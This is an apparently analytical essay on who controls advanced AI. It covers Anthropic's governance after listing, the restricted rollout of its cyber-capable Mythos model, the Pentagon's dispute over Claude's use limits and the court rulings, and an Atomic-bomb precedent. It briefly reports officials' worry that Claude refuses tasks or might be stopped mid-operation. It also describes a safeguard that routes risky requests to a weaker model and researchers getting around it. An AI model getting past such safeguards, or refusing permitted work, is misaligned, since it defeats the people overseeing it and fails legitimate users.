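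Shareholders can sue Anthropic's directors, but not its trustees, for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Now that Anthropic is listed, such a suit requires a stake of at least $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A small fund can therefore sue the directors even if it can never win a shareholder vote.

Until October the public couldn't read the trust's terms. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticised the company for seeking investors while keeping those terms secret. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its S-1.

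### The defence of insulating the company

Anthropic's defenders think shareholders would otherwise push it to put short-term profit first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's directors would have had more freedom to refuse.

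That legal freedom would be of little use if investors could elect directors who wanted to sell, but the founders' share and the trust's share prevent this. They would also let Anthropic delay a profitable model for six months without any risk that shareholders would replace the board in response.

Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that investors needn't lose money by giving up control. But the difference may arise partly because founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes,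 and the figures don't measure whether the public benefits.

Listed PBCs have little track record at this scale. The eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems are earlier examples, but all are far smaller, and none makes a product that its leaders think could endanger humanity.

### Few people, with wide discretion

The same protection leaves control of Anthropic with very few people. Four founders can direct Class F and, if the trustees decide by majority, three trustees can direct Class T, so seven people could choose the entire board. If Anthropic had a dominant system, everyone else would depend on those seven people's judgement, and no shareholder vote could replace them.

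Gadinis doubts that the trust could do much to restrain the founders. He said it can't control directors' day-to-day decisions and, if it disagrees with them, must go to the trouble of removing them. The seventh director's position might prevent it from removing a majority.

The public purpose is also vague enough to justify many decisions. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress towards five goals: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety a universal practice backed by law, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. A faster release might help doctors find new drugs but leave less time for safety tests. Anthropic decides how much weight each goal gets, and the trust adds a commentary at the end of the report.

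Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and so fail to ask how to measure the benefit. She expects the real test to come when serving the public hurts the business. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over limits on military use is an early example. A founder with secure control can accept that harm, but is also hard to remove after misjudging what the public needs.

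Gadinis is more hopeful about disclosure. A listed company must publish its finances and answer investors' questions, and he thinks this could restrain Anthropic as much as its special shares do. Ellen Aprill, an emeritus professor at Loyola Law School, complained that OpenAI has to publish so little that it is hard to know how well it is governed. Anthropic's listing should lead to more disclosure of matters that affect the share price. It may lead to much less disclosure about a model that behaves badly in an internal test, unless the incident is serious enough to harm the business.

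### Pressure from suppliers and competitors

The founders' votes protect them from shareholders but not from companies that supply chips and money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private stock sale. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which halved the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from it. Broadcom, which leases Anthropic computing equipment, bought about $1 billion.

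Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent on that equipment. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of certain terms. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose financing as well as sales if it refused a very profitable use of Claude. Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12 per cent.

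Anthropic has several suppliers and a large cash reserve, so it depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2023. No single company could put it out of business by withdrawing support, though losing Google's or Amazon's computers would still slow it down badly.

Competition may limit the founders more than any of these contracts do. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It also says it won't slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does. The founders could outvote shareholders who wanted faster releases and still release quickly because OpenAI and Google were close behind.

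## Claude Mythos: a company decides who may use its strongest model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how an attacker could use them. Despite competition from other AI companies, Anthropic's managers gave access only to about 50 organisations they had chosen. For a few months, one company therefore decided who could use an ability that no public model matched. Mythos was still not a dominant system, because rivals were close behind and its clearest lead was in one field.

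### What Mythos could do, and why Anthropic held it back

Finding serious flaws in well-tested software used to require skills that few people have. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the access programme of that name, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. It found some in every major operating system and web browser, and some had survived decades of human review. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

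Outside testers also found a large improvement, according to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model when it announced Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks.

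The same skill helps people repair software and attack it. Anthropic said no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model. It also expected other companies to build similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to have a head start. The security expert Alex Stamos feared that once the ability spread, every ransomware gang could find and use new flaws at minimal cost, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

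### The first users and the later ones

Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch. Seven were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud business. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, most of which it didn't name. It offered them all up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

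Amazon, Google and Broadcom also supply Anthropic with computers, chips or money. Any sensible list would have included them because so many people depend on their software. But Anthropic had published no selection rules that would let outsiders check whether business ties had influenced its other choices.

Access changed several times over the year.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic offered | Who could use it |
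|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Members of Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Fable 5, the same model with safeguards | The public |
| 12 June | Neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 | Nobody, after a government order |
| 26 June to 1 July | Both models again | Approved American organisations for Mythos 5, then the public for Fable 5 |
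| 21 August | Security scans by Mythos 5 | Corporate customers, who received the results but couldn't instruct the model |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1, under a new application system | Vetted organisations and some individuals |
| November | Mythos 5.2, under the same system | Vetted organisations and some individuals |

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that an attack on the software of any member of the June group could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members on this basis is a reasonable way to ration scarce access, but it favours large suppliers over the small organisations that depend on them. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

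The company also decided when its safeguards were ready. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the new safeguards "robust enough". They use separate AI systems to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. The American government, the British institute and private firms had tested these safeguards, but Anthropic decided whether the results were good enough.

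### What the chosen organisations gained

Within a month, most of the first partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The partners could start repairs before attackers had comparable AI. A bank in the programme also used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

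Organisations outside the programme shared some of the benefit. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a small hospital becomes safer as soon as it installs the update. But the hospital couldn't use Mythos to examine a booking system its own staff had written. It could use a weaker public model, which would still help. In three weeks, corporate customers used one of Anthropic's public models to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

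Small security firms were also at a commercial disadvantage, because a startup competing with CrowdStrike had to sell its services without the model CrowdStrike was using. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. At that point Anthropic still had no formal application system for Mythos and no date for starting one. Lobbying favours firms that already know someone at Anthropic or can pay people to make their case.

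### Volunteers with too many bug reports

Much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Volunteers maintain a lot of it. In a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, six in ten called themselves "unpaid hobbyists" and over a third had considered quitting, according to IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026).

Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Many maintainers therefore received the model's findings without being able to use the model. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws as of early June.

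These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because many of the reports were recent and some fixes go unannounced. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. Companies in the programme could use Mythos to draft fixes as well as find flaws, while volunteers without access had to write fixes alone or with a weaker model.

Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million in credits for using Claude. The credits can pay for Claude to draft a repair, but not for the time volunteers spend checking it.

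### Governments outside and inside the programme

Tech Policy Press reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results within six days of the April announcement. The rest of Europe had much less contact with Anthropic. Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's said it was talking to the company, according to Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026). That agency had not yet been able to test the model. Officials in the other countries had to prepare for attacks by AI like Mythos without seeing what it could do.

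Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that once the EU's AI Office could enforce its rules in August, it would make sure it got access if needed. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the EU its new model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed at the start of June to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

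The American government had a say in who else got access to Mythos. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security, and Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access to the model, as Futurism reports. They also feared that more users would leave too little computing power for the government. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

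Five weeks later Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with the government on the expansion. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, all friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America. *Anthropic Mythos Model*, from the trade site TeckNexus, says that the White House controlled foreign access and that the European Commission had to ask it for permission, but Anthropic has said only that it consulted the government.

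The government's power became clearer on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials sent a letter ordering the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not detail the officials' concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it blocked all users from both models.

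Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new safeguard, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The public got Fable 5 back after 19 days. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, while foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended on 30 June.

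### How long the lead lasted

The public got most of Mythos's capabilities after nine weeks through Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic kept its lead in cybersecurity for longer, but exactly how long is hard to measure because developers test their models on different tasks.

OpenAI offered a specialised cybersecurity model within about three weeks. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher's newsletter, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, after criticising Anthropic for restricting Mythos. But in June Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as the best model in the world at cybersecurity, and it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

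Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* provides the best later comparison. On one cybersecurity test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3. Each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable. They suggest that OpenAI had at least matched the first Mythos within about seven months, but that Anthropic had a better model by then.

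OpenAI's arrival gave rejected applicants another supplier to try, as the EU's experience showed. But OpenAI also vets users of its least restricted models. If both companies ask for the same evidence, such as a registered business and a record of security work, they will probably turn away many of the same people, so having a second supplier will do less to spread access.

### What fair selection would need

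Applicants need to know the rules. The October system, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out, is a large improvement on private lobbying. It has three levels:

- **Defense Access** is for everyday security work. Individuals can apply, including volunteer maintainers, if they have a paid account and prove their identity. Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. A small firm without the usual accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. The target is two weeks, but demand has made reviews slower.
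- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the American government and sets no deadline.

Published rules can speed up routine decisions. Under an earlier version of the programme, AppSec Santa's author had work blocked one morning and was approved that afternoon. But an impostor can also use the rules to learn what to forge. A foreign intelligence service could register a company and wait a year. Anthropic reduces this risk by preferring evidence it can check in public registries and by keeping most users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. These precautions burden honest users, some of whom handle confidential material.

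Rejected applicants also need an appeal. They can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic makes the new decision too. The company can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A real appeal would go to someone who had no part in the first decision and had to give reasons. This would take staff away from a queue that is already too long, and attackers could learn from detailed reasons how Anthropic recognises them. Letting users keep their access during an appeal would be dangerous if they had in fact breached the policies, so it would be better to suspend access immediately and promise a hearing within days.

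The hardest change would be to let someone outside the company choose. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could compare a hospital's claim with Apple's without regard to which was the better customer. But it would need to know what the model could do and where applicants were vulnerable, which would give spies another place to steal that information. It would also need time to hire staff and agree on rules, and even a short delay would use up part of a head start that lasts a few months.

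An outside body that decides who gets access isn't necessarily impartial either. When the White House opposed giving more users access in April, it wanted computing power for its own agencies, and in June it gave Anthropic no detailed reasons for its order. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. An international body might be fairer to Europeans, though its members would have to agree on which countries to exclude.

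With a lead this short, the company could reasonably choose the first few dozen users itself if it published its rules and opened applications within weeks. Anthropic took six months to do so for Mythos. If no rival were going to catch up, a few months' delay in setting up an independent body to choose users would do much less harm than leaving the choice with the company permanently.

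## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a government disputes a company's limits on use

In February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos, Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department over how the military could use Claude. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the model for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the government declared the company a "supply chain risk". No American company had received that label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). By December, one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the government.

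### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks a target and attacks it without a person's approval.

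That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a similar clause.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

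Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth told all companies that did business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

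### The argument for elected control

The government's main argument is about who has the authority to decide. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei, and Congress can ban a weapon or a form of surveillance. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks a supplier the military depends on creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

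Officials also doubted that Claude would work when they needed it. Anthropic trains the model to refuse some tasks, and in 2025 the commercial version had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the questioning to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said he was left doubting whether Anthropic would let its software keep running.

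The evidence for sabotage is weak. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model the military has already installed. Before the sanctions, Amodei had also told officials that he didn't object to Claude's use in the operation. The government has a better argument against the idea of phoning Anthropic, because a commander under fire can't wait for a company to decide.

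### The argument for a supplier's right to refuse

Anthropic had a different reason for each of its two limits. It objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude would make mistakes. Amodei told Michael that the company set its limits because it knew how its models fail, and that he was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. An engine maker that knows its engine overheats has a similar reason to refuse to sell it for a fighter jet, even if the air force would accept the risk.

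On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers, and an AI could use them to study millions of people, which a few analysts could never do. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, also argued in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that existing law does too little to restrain such surveillance. "All lawful uses" is a particularly weak limit on surveillance because the executive branch often decides for itself, in secret, what the law permits.

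Anthropic said the department could simply buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

Unlike the surveillance argument, the safety argument stops applying once the model is reliable enough, so it is the more modest of the two. A company that forbids whatever Congress has failed to regulate is in effect making rules for the government, and other companies might choose much worse rules. But Anthropic was only declining to take part, not trying to stop the government from doing the same thing with another supplier's AI. That makes its position much easier to defend while other suppliers exist.

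### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because each law sends challenges to a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress acted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a product or system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
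| What the supplier loses | Work on the department's national security systems | Agency contracts, and subcontracts on agency work |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result by December 2026 | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second while it considered the case. The court weighed limited financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude for work covered by the second designation.

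On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She agreed that the department could choose any vendor it liked, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, and the government's lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to bar military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

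The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. He read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean skilfully controlling something, whatever the motive, so Anthropic's control over what Claude will do counted despite the company's good intentions. He also thought it made little difference that Anthropic couldn't change an installed model, because the military will need new versions, which Anthropic trains.

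On that reading, almost any AI developer could be a supply-chain risk, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, warns that the government could use the law to coerce its suppliers. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the court relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind. Judge Karen Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent that the law covered subversive acts carried out by deception, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

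The different definitions explain part of the disagreement between the courts, but not their opposite views on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument, which relies on the order of events. The department had worked happily with Anthropic through years of public advocacy for AI safety, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. It acted only when he refused the contract term. Lin relied instead on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's hostility "through the press" as a reason to consider it more dangerous.

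Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal led to the break. It explains less well why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, when cancelling the contract would have ended the disagreement over its terms. But that order was at issue in Lin's court, and Katsas had to rule only on the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major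 cases since 2018. Until it does, Anthropic remains excluded from Defense Department work. Lin's ruling removed the wider bans, but both cases could go through years of appeals.

### What the government can compel

The government's main legal tools differ in whether they can give the military the AI it wanted. Exclusion punishes a company for refusing but doesn't provide that AI.

| Tool | What the government can do with it | What it can't do, or may not be able to do |
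|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | Insist on contract terms, buy elsewhere or exclude a supplier | Make an unwilling company sell |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' | Possibly, make it build a product it doesn't offer |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals at home | Make a company supply the military |

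Export controls can still hurt a company badly. In June, they forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official could threaten a similar order to win a concession in another dispute, though a court might object if the company could prove the two were linked.

Only the Defense Production Act comes close to what Hegseth wanted. How well it would have worked depends on whether Anthropic's limits were in the contract or in the model. Lin found that the military's usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. An order to supply the same model on different terms would therefore have covered a product the company already made. If Claude's training also led it to refuse to choose targets, the order would have been much more like telling a carmaker to design a tank, because Anthropic would have had to train a new version.

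The act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. It would also have been hard to prove whether researchers forced to retrain a model were doing their best. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so these questions were never tested.

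### What the other suppliers changed

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. The other leading developers had also accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of uses the company objected to, but it probably did little to stop the military from pursuing them.

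Competition also made the sanctions easier for the government to impose, because it could replace Claude with a rival model. Anthropic had other customers, so neither side could do the other decisive harm. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it still completed its stock listing in November.

Having several AI suppliers may still offer little choice if they all fear the same punishment, because the government would then set the limits on military use for all of them. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Some employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have shared this concern, since they filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

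The government's response to Mythos gave some indication of how it behaves when it can't find a substitute. Within about six weeks of the March designations, Amodei was discussing the model with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The episode also suggests that a strong enough technical lead can matter more to officials than a formal ban.

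### The same quarrel with one capable supplier

If Claude had been the only highly capable AI in February 2026, Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations would have been much closer to the truth. Amodei's refusal would have decided whether American forces could use advanced AI to choose targets at all. He could have extended the refusal to other uses the following year, and voters who disagreed could not have removed him.

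If Anthropic had owned the only highly capable AI, the government could not have excluded the company without denying itself the technology. It would have had to accept the limits, compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act or take the model by law, perhaps as a step towards full public ownership. Courts might have stopped a seizure, as they did after President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress. But judges might be more reluctant to return the only highly capable AI to a private company, and the government could have time to copy the model before they ruled.

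A successful government seizure of Claude would be harder to correct than a refusal by Anthropic. If Anthropic wrongly withheld Claude, the country would lack a useful tool until Congress or a court acted. If the government wrongly took Claude to use for surveillance, it would gain new power over the legislators, judges and journalists who might object. The government also already has police and an army, which Anthropic does not. So a company's refusal seems the less dangerous mistake, provided the company withholds the AI and doesn't use it to gain power for itself. Refusal would be a much worse mistake if a hostile country were about to catch up.

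The courts' reasoning would also apply less well if there were only one AI supplier. In April, the D.C. Circuit could describe the possible harm as financial and confined to one company because the military and the public had other AI to use. With one supplier, the court would in effect be deciding whether anyone outside the executive branch could limit how that branch uses AI. Congress would do better to settle the permitted uses before then, while both sides have less to lose.

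### The request to pause code-breaking research

A second dispute concerned what developers may research. The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that unpublished discoveries by the two companies had alarmed the agency. Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, despite rumours that Anthropic had.

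Anthropic and OpenAI answered on 5 December with a joint statement that announced no pause. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses they found, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. They said they had limited who could see the results and were working on safeguards to stop their models from helping people invent new attacks. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

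If the reports are right, the NSA had a reasonable motive. Banks, governments and phone makers may need years to replace a broken form of encryption, and until they finish, anyone who learns of the weakness can exploit it. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes. A research team that reported to it would give it early knowledge of flaws, which it might prefer to use before anyone repaired them.

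The Pentagon had to put its demand to Anthropic in writing under specific laws, which let judges examine its reasons. An informal request leaves much less for a court to review. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's effort to a secret regulatory regime. A company can refuse such a request, but Anthropic had learned in March that refusing the Defense Department could have consequences. A pause by two companies would still have left Google, Chinese developers and university researchers free to find the same flaws. If there were only one capable developer, a private request could stop the research completely, and the public might never learn of the request.

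## The American atomic monopoly and proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

Anthropic, a private company, owned Claude, so the Pentagon had to negotiate with it. A government that built the leading AI itself, or took it over, would have no supplier to negotiate with. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. The United States began a large-scale effort to build it in 1942, used it in 1945 and was the only country to have it until 1949.

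### Who knew about the bomb, and who decided to use it

The US Army took over the research in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract, but the government owned them. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making.

The Roosevelt administration hid the Manhattan Project's cost in larger military budgets. In 1944 it told seven leaders of the House and Senate about the project because it needed their help to get more money approved without a debate. Bostrom notes that even these leaders received very little information. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about the project's plants in 1943 but dropped the matter at the request of Henry Stimson, the war secretary. Truman learned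 the details only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945. Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April, less than 15 weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

By then the plans were well advanced. On 1 June a committee under Stimson recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Some of the project's scientists wanted to demonstrate the bomb somewhere uninhabited first, and about 70 signed a petition to Truman, which officials never passed on to him. Groves drafted the order of 25 July, which Stimson and the army's chief of staff approved. Under it, the air force was to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no separate decision. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman prohibited further atomic attacks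 without his express permission.

The president therefore had the final say throughout, but Truman, whom voters had elected only as vice president, inherited a project that would go ahead unless he stopped it. Roosevelt had approved it for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued, and only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason. This suggests that a government AI project might not slow down once it was clearly ahead.

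### What became of Britain's right of consent

Britain had its own bomb research, which it merged with the American project under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the joint work. The agreement also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

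On 4 July 1945, a month after Stimson's committee made its recommendation, Britain consented to the bombing of Japan and set no conditions. The British had a formal veto, but they had no bomb of their own and little wish to quarrel with their main ally during a war.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, unless both countries chose to end it. When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this agreement, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

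*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by State Department official R. Gordon Arneson, describes what followed. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with plants to make plutonium, one of the bomb's two possible explosives. Truman answered that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. The next year Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, passed a law that severely restricted what officials could share with any foreign country.

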